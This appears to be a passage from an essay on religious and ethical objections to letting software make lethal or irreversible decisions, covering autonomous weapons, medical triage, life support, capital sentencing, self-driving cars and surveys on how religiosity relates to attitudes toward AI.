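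Love of neighbour is also an argument for a different weapon from the commander's. Arkin's best idea was a robot that waits, lets the other side shoot first and risks its own destruction. The munition over the farmland does none of this, and destroys itself only by killing someone. A Christian who argued consistently from love would ask for machines that hold fire when the target is uncertain, and would have to persuade an army to accept lost machines and missed targets.

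The commander might get most of what she wants without letting software choose human targets. A commentary in National Catholic Reporter suggests that when Leo wrote of AI protecting civilians, he may have had in mind the drones Ukraine uses to shoot down Russian drones that attack its cities. If an interceptor works, it saves the people below and may kill nobody. But it can't stop the men with rifles she has to deal with.

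### What each side has to accept

If the machine is more accurate, and the army does not use it more often, the absolutist has to accept four avoidable deaths for every hundred strikes in the invented example. Her rule becomes harder to keep as machines improve. If they wrongly killed one person where soldiers killed 10, she would have to accept nine avoidable deaths. She could let the prohibition give way once the numbers became large enough, as Purves and his colleagues do with their argument about right reasons. But then she would have to say how many deaths are enough, and she could no longer say that people may never hand over the decision. If she believes that God has reserved it for human beings, she also has no authority to make an exception.

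The consequentialist has to accept that a sufficiently accurate machine may choose whom to kill, even if no person has examined its reasons or ever learns the dead man's name. She can object that nobody looked at him only if looking would have improved the result. Simpson and Müller would also let the machine choose, but they avoid some of the harsher consequences by requiring that civilians be safer than before.

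She should also want the weapon withdrawn, however accurate it is, if officers order 200 strikes where they used to order 100 and the extra strikes achieve nothing that justifies the deaths. To judge this, she needs to know how many strikes there were, which of them relied on software, and whom they killed by mistake. In al-Rawi's case, the American military could not say which strikes had relied on software, even for a single night.

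## Does the objection reach beyond weapons to hospitals, courts and cars?

Software is also used outside war where lives are at stake. Doctors use it to rank patients for scarce treatment, judges consult programs that predict who will offend again, and driverless cars have to react when a crash is coming. The authority and agency arguments, if sound, should hold in these cases too, and it counts against them if they forbid things that hardly anyone minds.

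### "Lethal or otherwise irreversible"

Some religious writers want a rule that covers more than weapons. Nevins ruled that humans must authorise lethal actions "whether in transportation, medicine or in warfare". Leo XIV wrote that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The sentence appears under a heading about weapons, but the reasons he gives (conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person) are not specific to war.

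Taken literally, "irreversible" covers too much. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. If it wrongly withholds a shock, the patient may die before a doctor arrives. Yet few people think a human should approve each shock.

A narrower reading fits an earlier chapter of the encyclical, where Leo discusses software that decides on jobs, credit and public services. He asks that people be able to find out who must account for a decision, challenge it and have the harm put right. A bank can reverse its refusal of a loan, but nobody can put right a wrongful death, so a person has to judge the case beforehand. Leo doesn't state this reasoning, but it would explain why he groups lethal decisions with other irreversible ones. It also allows the defibrillator, because the patient and her doctor made their decision when they agreed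 to implant it.

### Beds, livers and letting die

A hospital might have one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. Software might estimate that the first has a 70 per cent chance of surviving in that bed and the second 40 per cent, and so rank the first higher. If the second patient then dies of pneumonia, the software has allocated a chance of life to somebody else, but it has not killed him.

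That description assumes that killing differs from letting die, as most religious traditions hold. The American philosopher James Rachels attacked the distinction in 1975 with a story about two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in his bath. The other goes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. But he is also guilty under Catholic teaching, in which an omission intended to cause death is a kind of killing. The doctors with one bed want both patients to live, so we can learn little about them from the story.

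Jewish law has a case closer to theirs. Two travellers in the wilderness have enough water for only one of them to reach a settlement (Bava Metzia 62a). Ben Petora taught that they should share it and die, so that neither has to watch the other's death. Rabbi Akiva taught that the one who holds the water may drink it, because his own life comes first. Nevins describes how Ephraim Oshry, a rabbi in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, applied this. Oshry held that people may save themselves even if this leaves others in danger, but may not actively kill. He therefore justified the Jewish officials who gave work permits to half of the ghetto's workers, although this made the other half more likely to die.

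The authority argument hardly applies to ranking patients. A doctor doesn't need authority to kill in order to give a hospital bed to one patient rather than another, so she has no such authority to pass to a program.

The agency argument does apply. *Antiqua et nova* (Vatican, 2025) teaches that decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person". The Vatican's Academy for Life and a federation of Catholic doctors accept software that sorts patients by risk, as long as it stays subordinate to the physician's reasoning (Vatican, 2025). They warn physicians not to let technological results hypnotise them. So the program may estimate the 70 and the 40, but a doctor must decide who gets the bed.

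The Vatican separately objects to software that chooses patients mainly by cost or efficiency, because this penalises the most fragile. This objection is to the criteria, so it would apply equally to a human administrator who used them. In a Catholic Review interview about the encyclical, Daly reported hearing that AI denies insurance claims hundreds at a time, whereas a person would have to spend time on each case and see its nuances. This is hearsay, but it illustrates the worry behind the agency argument.

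Human judgement of each case has its own dangers. In the early 1960s, when dialysis was very scarce, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive it. Its members, who included a minister and a banker, had consciences and looked at each candidate as an individual. But they considered the candidates' income, education and likely future contribution, and critics nicknamed them the "God committee". Paul Ramsey, the Methodist who based just war theory on love, argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that a lottery would usually be better, because nobody is fit to compare the worth of human lives.

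Since 2002 the United States has ranked adults waiting for a liver largely by a score calculated from blood tests. Nobody assesses their character, and most people consider this fairer than the Seattle method. If the agency argument required a fresh human judgement about every person on the list, it would rule out both the liver score and Ramsey's lottery.

In section 103, Leo objects to giving an algorithm the power to select "who is worthy or not" when nobody bears responsibility for the judgement. That objection applies to some hospital software, but not to everything that ranks patients. A lottery does not measure worth. The liver score measures urgency by a published rule, which doctors can defend and change, and a surgeon may still refuse an organ that doesn't suit her patient. The objection would apply to a secret program that ranked patients by their expected value to society, because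 it would judge their worth without anyone bearing responsibility.

### Ending life support

Software can also advise doctors to stop treating a patient. The Catholic Church distinguishes ordinary treatment, which people are normally obliged to accept, from extraordinary treatment, which they may refuse. In 1957 Pope Pius XII explained that treatment is ordinary if it imposes no grave burden on the patient or others, given the circumstances. The terms do not refer to how advanced the technology is, so a ventilator may be ordinary for a young woman recovering from an operation, while antibiotics may be extraordinary for a man in the last days of cancer.

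Deciding which is which takes more than a forecast. A program might correctly predict that a man has a one in ten chance of leaving hospital after six painful weeks, but that doesn't settle whether he should endure them. According to the Catechism, the patient should make that decision if he is able to, and otherwise those with the legal right to act for him should make it. A hospital that let software decide would take the decision away from the patient as well as from his doctor.

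However, a review published in 2006 found that relatives correctly predicted what patients would want only about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's writings and past choices to predict what he would want if he could no longer speak. Nevins had already asked whether a virtual agent might be compared to a person who makes medical decisions on a patient's behalf, though his ruling requires a human to authorise any lethal action. If a program predicted a patient's wishes far more accurately than his daughter could, she would have a strong reason to consult it, but she might still think that somebody who loved him should make the decision and live with it.

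Many Orthodox rabbis regard switching off a ventilator as killing, but allow doctors to withhold a new round of treatment from a dying patient who does not want it. Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 follows this distinction. Its drafters proposed fitting ventilators with timers, so that the machine stops at a set hour unless someone resets the timer. Doctors who let the timer run out are therefore declining to renew treatment rather than interrupting it.

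Here a device takes the final step so that no person has to. A critic may call this a legal fiction, since everyone in the room knows what will happen when the time runs out. But people still decide whether to reset the timer, and they know which patient they are deciding about, whereas nobody made such a decision about the man in the orchard. The agency argument therefore does not apply to the clock, though it would if software chose the hour from its own forecast and nobody reviewed the case.

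### Sentences of death

A death sentence issued by software would take a life, even if a human executioner carried it out. The authority argument also applies more directly to such a sentence than to the munition, because Aquinas compared God's authority over life to a court's, and the Roman rule against transferring the power to condemn people was originally about judges.

American courts already use software for lesser decisions, such as assessing risk and setting bail, according to the ABA Journal. The journal also reports that in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a program's risk score at sentencing. Courts could plausibly use such software in capital cases too. Jurors in Texas may impose a death sentence only if they find it probable that the defendant will commit more violence, and risk software makes that kind of forecast.

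For Catholics the death penalty is already inadmissible, so courts have no power to execute that they could delegate to a machine. But the Vatican's objection to scoring people by their past behaviour also applies to prison sentences. The Vatican quotes Pope Francis, who said that algorithms must not exclude mercy or "the hope that people are able to change". Evolve's *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a Jewish essay, says that systems used to reject job and loan applicants learn from past human decisions, including racist ones, and complains that courts have adopted very similar systems.

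Jewish law leaves the least room for a mechanical judge. It requires twenty-three judges and two witnesses in a capital case. The rabbis also barred childless men from judging such cases, and Rabbi Judah extended the bar to cruel men (Sanhedrin 36b). The usual explanation is that a judge needs compassion. These exclusions give the agency argument better textual support than anything in the laws of war.

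The rabbis also refused to convict on probability, however high. In one story, Shimon ben Shetach sees a man chase another into a ruin, runs after them, and finds the pursuer holding a bloody sword over the dying victim. He tells the man that he is plainly guilty, but that the court cannot condemn him without two witnesses (Sanhedrin 37b). Maimonides argued that if judges could execute on very strong evidence, they would next accept slightly weaker evidence, until they were killing people on a guess. He thought it better to free a thousand guilty people than to execute one innocent person. Under this rule, a court could not convict someone because a program was 99.9 per cent sure of their guilt.

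Brand's *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* summarises arguments about whether AI can "pasken", or give rulings in Jewish law. Some writers hold that only humans can be judges and witnesses, and that a machine cannot fill a position of trust because it can neither lie nor tell the truth. The argument about trust is weaker than it looks, because Jewish law also excludes people whose honesty is not in doubt. According to the Talmud, even Moses and Aaron could not have testified about a close relative, because God had decreed it and not because anyone doubted their word (Bava Batra 159a). Traditional law also bars women from most testimony, which does not imply that they lack a conscience. These exclusions depend on who has God's permission to fill the role, so they fit the authority argument better than the agency argument.

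Software might have a place on the defendant's side. The Mishnah lets everyone present, including the students, argue for acquittal in a capital case, but not for conviction (Sanhedrin 4:1). By analogy, a court could consider a program's output when it shows a weakness in the prosecution's evidence, and ignore the same program's output when it points to guilt.

In Islamic law, Ezadi Fard (2023), of Mazandaran University in Iran, concludes that a judgement made by AI "cannot be legitimate", and that a judge may use AI only as a tool, for its memory and ability to process information. Iran has the death penalty, so such a judgement could decide whether someone lives. Twelver Shi'i tradition also contains something very like a commission for judges. Jurists trace a judge's authority to a saying of the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, who told his followers to take their disputes to a man learned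 in the Imams' teachings because he had appointed such men to judge them. Anyone defending AI judges would have to show that al-Sadiq could have meant to include a program.

Muslim jurists of all schools have generally held that doubt should prevent the fixed punishments for certain crimes. When a program reports a probability, the doubt is explicit, whereas human witnesses can also be wrong but do not state their chance of error as a number.

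There is less official guidance than one might expect. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, an international council of jurists, permits AI by default in *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on six conditions, including that its purpose be lawful and that it bring benefit and prevent harm. The resolution does not mention judges, hospitals or killing, though it recommends studying whether Islamic law would allow AI to have legal personality.

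### The arrow and the car

Mois Navon, a founding engineer of the driving-technology company Mobileye, teaches Jewish ethics. In a talk reported in YU News' *Mois Navon, Self-Driving Cars and the Trolley Problem* (2020), he asked how a car will decide who lives and who dies. He was adapting the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. The Jewish Journal (2017) had introduced his work with the example of a car that avoids a seven-car pile-up by causing a three-car one, and asked whether the driver, the manufacturer or the programmer would be to blame for the deaths.

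Jewish discussion of such cases starts from Sanhedrin 74a, where Rava asks a man who was told to kill or be killed why he should think his own blood is redder. Rava's point is that one may not murder one person to save another. Sefaria's *What would Waymo do?*, a collection of texts for studying driverless cars, sets this passage beside the case of attackers who demand that a group hand over one of its members. If the attackers name someone, Rabbi Yohanan lets the group hand him over, but Resh Lakish allows this only if he already deserves death. A pedestrian on the pavement has not been named and does not deserve death.

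The collection also includes a case from Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), an Israeli rabbi known as the Chazon Ish, after the title of his books. An arrow is flying towards many people, and somebody can deflect it so that it kills only one person standing elsewhere. The Chazon Ish suggested that this differs from handing a man over to attackers, which is in itself a cruel act and saves the others only because of what the attackers happen to want. Deflecting the arrow is in itself a rescue, and would still be one if nobody were standing in its new path. He thought it might therefore be right to reduce the number of deaths, but he hesitated because the rescuer kills the one person with his own hands. Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg, an authority on medical questions, thought the bystander should do nothing. *When the Arrow Came before the Trolley* (2018) traces how authorities on Jewish law have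 dealt with this conflict between saving many lives and the prohibition of murder.

A programmer is in an easier position than the man beside the arrow, because when she writes her rule, nobody is in danger yet and she doesn't know who will be. A rule that reduces deaths could lower the risk for everyone who uses the road, including a person who later dies because of it.

Nevins proposes a three-step rule. The car should first try to avoid endangering anyone. If it cannot avoid a collision, it should protect people before property. If someone is likely to die whatever it does, it should put its own passengers first, while doing what it can to reduce the danger to others. He bases the last step on Rabbi Akiva's ruling about the water, though he admits that Rava's question might require the car to swerve away from a pedestrian even if this killed the passenger.

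Akiva's ruling is poor support for that step, because the traveller who drinks leaves his companion to die of thirst, whereas a car that hits a pedestrian kills him. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving, whose members included a Catholic bishop, came close to the opposite conclusion, holding that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. It also forbade choosing between victims by age or sex, though it thought a general rule to reduce injuries might be justifiable.

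The engineer Chris Gerdes would avoid most of this by relying on traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he argues that drivers already have a social contract, set out in the law and in how courts interpret it. On this view, if a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, the car should treat her and the oncoming drivers as the law requires, following a choice that people made long before the crash.

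The authority argument gives no reason to prefer a human driver to a self-driving car. If swerving towards one person to save five is murder, neither has the right to do it, and if it is a rescue, neither needs authority to kill.

The agency argument is weaker here than in war, because a driver with one second to react usually brakes or swerves by reflex, without consulting her conscience. The programmer may have months to think and can ask other people's advice. A crash handled by software could therefore involve more human judgement than one handled by the driver. The farmland case was the reverse, because a soldier who met the man in the orchard could have learned something about him that the commander did not know. Nevins's exception for cases where waiting for a human would endanger life also covers every crash.

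This defence assumes that someone wrote the rule. Leo observes that developers now "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, without designing every detail. A car that learned to drive from millions of examples may contain no instruction about whom to hit. Its makers can still put it through thousands of simulated crashes before they sell it, and retrain it if it tends to endanger pedestrians. They will then have accepted a pattern of deaths without choosing any particular victim, much as the commander did when she launched the munition. Unlike the commander, who wanted the man in the orchard dead, they would much rather nobody died.

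## Do religious people object more than others?

Popes, rabbis and monks may object to autonomous weapons on religious grounds while ordinary believers hold different views. Psychologists and pollsters have asked ordinary people about AI and "playing God", and sometimes about weapons, and their results can help show whether faith explains the objection. If atheists condemn autonomous weapons as often as churchgoers do, belief in God can't be the main reason people condemn them. That wouldn't show whether the weapons deserve condemnation, because people sometimes reach a sound view for odd reasons and majorities can be wrong.

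### Aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, describe seven studies of people who dislike humans "playing God". In one, 365 Americans rated four technologies, including drones that "operate autonomously to fire missiles on enemy targets". They used seven-point scales to rate how far each technology involved playing God and how morally acceptable it was. Waytz and Young used a dictionary definition of playing God, which covered pretending to be a deity, trying to control people or events, and interfering in matters beyond the proper sphere of human influence.

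The more people thought a technology involved playing God, the less acceptable they tended to find it. In the table, a value of −1 would mean the two ratings moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship.

| Technology | Correlation between "playing God" and moral acceptability |
|---|---|
| Autonomous armed drones | −0.25 |
| Genetically modified organisms | −0.45 |
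| Childhood vaccines | −0.43 |
| Technologies and energy sources that contribute to climate change | −0.17 |

The correlation for drones is modest. Its square is about 0.06, so views on playing God account statistically for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how acceptable people found the drones. The correlation was stronger for vaccines, though one might expect it to be strongest for the weapon if participants had been thinking mainly of God's authority over life and death. Waytz and Young did not ask about drones with human pilots, so some participants may have been condemning drone strikes of any kind.

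In this study, religious people were no more averse to playing God than anyone else. They were more averse in some of the other studies, but both believers and unbelievers showed the aversion, and differences in religion did not explain why averse people condemned new technology. Waytz and Young suggest that an atheist may express the same worry by saying people should not tamper with nature. The main text of their article does not report whether believers judged the drones more harshly than atheists did.

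The researchers wrote a seven-item questionnaire for several of the studies, and Waytz and Young's *Aversion to Playing God Scale* gives it in full. One item, "Decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans", is close to the first premise of the authority argument, but a person who agrees with it ought to object to a soldier killing with a rifle too. Another item is the claim that a "nonhuman authority" should govern some domains, and someone who wanted machines in charge could agree with it if they took it literally. The researchers average all seven answers, so a high score does not identify people who accept the authority argument.

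A high score isn't associated with hostility to the armed forces either. When 304 Americans decided how to fund government agencies, those with higher scores favoured less money for the National Science Foundation (a correlation of −0.30) but more for the Department of Defense (0.21). The researchers had not expected the second result, and found that political outlook and religion affected it.

Some of the aversion seems to depend on novelty. In another study, 494 people read about an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. They still rated the new procedure as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 out of 7) and slightly less acceptable. In a later experiment, people who had first written about a time when they or someone they knew played God were a little more tolerant of scientific practices than people who had written about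 cooking a meal. If familiarity has the same effect on attitudes to weapons, some of today's critics may come to accept them. But familiarity gives no reason to change one's mind to someone who believes that God reserved the decision for human beings.

### Machines without minds

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Participants disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor fully feel. They disliked it even when the machine's decision turned out well.

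Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce this aversion in three ways: they limited the machine to giving advice, described it as more capable of feeling, and described it as more expert. Some of these changes helped, but Bigman and Gray concluded that the aversion was "difficult to eliminate". Limiting the machine to advice resembles an approval system.

These results fit the agency argument much better than the authority argument, because the participants complained about what machines lack. They also disliked machines that decided well, which suggests that many people's objection is partly deontological. But the objection needn't be absolute. In a survey experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he told them that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons.

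### Does thinking about God make people trust machines?

One well-known set of experiments seems to show that religion makes people more willing to rely on AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) ran eight experiments with 2,462 participants. They prompted some participants to think about God, then measured how willing they were to consider recommendations from AI rather than from people. The recommendations concerned films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

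Karataş and Cutright's explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and so makes human advice less appealing. They also thought that data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use automated financial advisers supported their conclusion.

Other researchers could not reproduce the main effect. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely followed the original procedures to repeat the five online experiments, but not the other three. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as a failure, with correlations such as 0.03, 0.02 and 0.00, none reliably different from zero. Moore and colleagues could not say why their results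 differed from the originals. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) pointed to two possible explanations, how well participants had followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. That may be right, but an effect that others could not reproduce is weak evidence about believers in general.

Even a robust effect would be weak evidence of how believers view the munition. A woman who asks a program to suggest a film still decides whether to watch it, and the worst outcome is a dull evening for herself. The munition made the decision instead of advising the commander, and the man in the orchard was the one who died. But if thinking about God does make people more aware of human error, it could make some believers more receptive to Arkin's argument that soldiers kill the wrong people.

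More religious people also seem to ask AI for moral advice more often. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies about their religiosity and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. People who called themselves more religious sought it more often (correlations of 0.21 and 0.27). So did people who prayed and attended services more often (0.31 and 0.33), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

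People who prayed and attended services more often also sought more moral advice from sources that were neither religious nor AI. This habit statistically accounted for about four-fifths of the association in the first study and about two-thirds in the second. Religious people were also somewhat more willing to see AI as a moral authority, though in the second study that difference was no longer clear after the same adjustments.

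A Catholic can ask a chatbot whether to forgive her brother and still agree with Pope Leo that no machine may decide to kill someone. For many believers, seeking advice is part of exercising their consciences. This is a problem for the agency argument only if they stop judging the advice, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

### Religious people who distrust AI

Other researchers have found that religious people are warier of AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys, one of a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and one of 411 religious Americans. The more religious respondents were more anxious about AI in the Chilean survey and had more negative attitudes towards it in the American one. The researchers examined whether belief in creation in the image of God, aversion to playing God or moral progressivism might explain this, and suggest that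 social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature play a part.

*Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots* likewise found, in a global survey of 1,263 people, that more religious people had more negative attitudes to robots. The pattern is less clear when people report their emotions. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians' feelings about AI were moderate and slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers' feelings were the most varied and intense.

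These results don't necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, because someone can worry about what AI will do to society and still ask a chatbot for advice. But "attitudes to AI" cover so many things that they are a poor guide to what someone thinks of a weapon. A person who fears chatbots might still welcome an automatic system that shoots down missiles.

Two further problems make it hard to attribute the difference to religion. First, religious Americans are on average more conservative, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* links conservatism itself to distrust of AI. Second, AI may weaken religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment with 1,400 people in which those who read about advances in AI then reported weaker religious conviction than those who read about advances in science. If this also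 happens outside the laboratory, people who are comfortable with AI may be less religious partly because they have had more contact with it.

### Polls on weapons and on the pope

The best-known polls on the weapons themselves are those Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In results published in 2021, 61 per cent of people across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it. About two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said the weapons would be unaccountable.

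The popularity of the answer about a moral line doesn't show which argument people had in mind, because a believer in the authority argument and an atheist who thinks machines lack a conscience could both choose it. Opposition was 76 per cent in Sweden, one of the world's least religious countries, and 73 per cent in Turkey, where most people are Muslims, so it can evidently be high with or without widespread religious belief. The national figures cannot show whether devout Swedes object more than other Swedes.

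Many people answer such questions without having thought much about the subject. *Killer AI is already here* (Mother Jones, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which only 8 per cent of Americans said they had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, after months of reporting on it. Opinion may be changing. *Jumătate dintre tinerii americani cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that a Reagan Institute survey in November found Americans growing more sceptical of AI in the armed forces.

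Pollsters also asked Americans about some of Leo's statements within days of his encyclical on AI. Scanlon reports in *Poll* that 83 per cent agreed with him that AI systems do not feel joy or pain and do not know from within what responsibility means. This is close to a premise of the agency argument, and support for it extends well beyond Catholics, who make up only about a fifth of American adults. But someone can accept the premise and still see the munition as a useful tool, as Clint Hinote does. A smaller majority, 61 per cent, agreed that aspects of AI can do good as long as human dignity is protected, which hardly anyone on either side of the weapons debate would deny. Scanlon mentions no question about weapons and does not separate the answers by faith.

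The pope's popularity is a poor substitute for such a question. Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) found that 78 per cent of American Catholics had a favourable view of him in the week after he presented the encyclical, compared with 84 per cent the previous August. He was also in a public dispute with President Trump over Iran, so the fall isn't clear evidence of how Catholics received his teaching on AI. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans. That survey can't measure the reception either, because a church-software company ran it in March, two months before the encyclical, and the questions about AI concerned ministry.

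### Mostly American Christians

Much of the experimental evidence about religion comes from Americans, and most religious Americans are Christians. All the participants in Waytz and Young's seven studies lived in the United States. Among the 695 people in Zheng and colleagues' studies, 400 were Christians, but only eight were Muslims, eight Jews, seven Hindus and six Buddhists. Six people are too few to draw conclusions about Buddhists. The Chilean survey adds another country, but one with a largely Christian history.

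"Playing God" means different things in different religious traditions. Waytz and Young note that a strict reading of the Islamic doctrine of God's oneness would forbid people to take on God's role, while some Sufis (Muslim mystics) think God can act through people who take on divine traits. A Theravada Buddhist who thinks every intentional killing harms the killer might score low on a questionnaire about God's authority and still condemn the commander more severely than a Baptist who scores high.

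Researchers could better test whether faith explains the objection by giving people three versions of the story of the man killed in the orchard. In one, a soldier shoots him. In another, the munition kills him. In the third, the munition has a conscience and can answer for what it did. If believers and atheists both objected to the ordinary munition but only believers still objected to the one with a conscience, something like the authority argument would probably explain the difference. If neither group objected to the third version, the believers' objection would seem to rest on the agency argument, whatever their churches had taught them about God and death.
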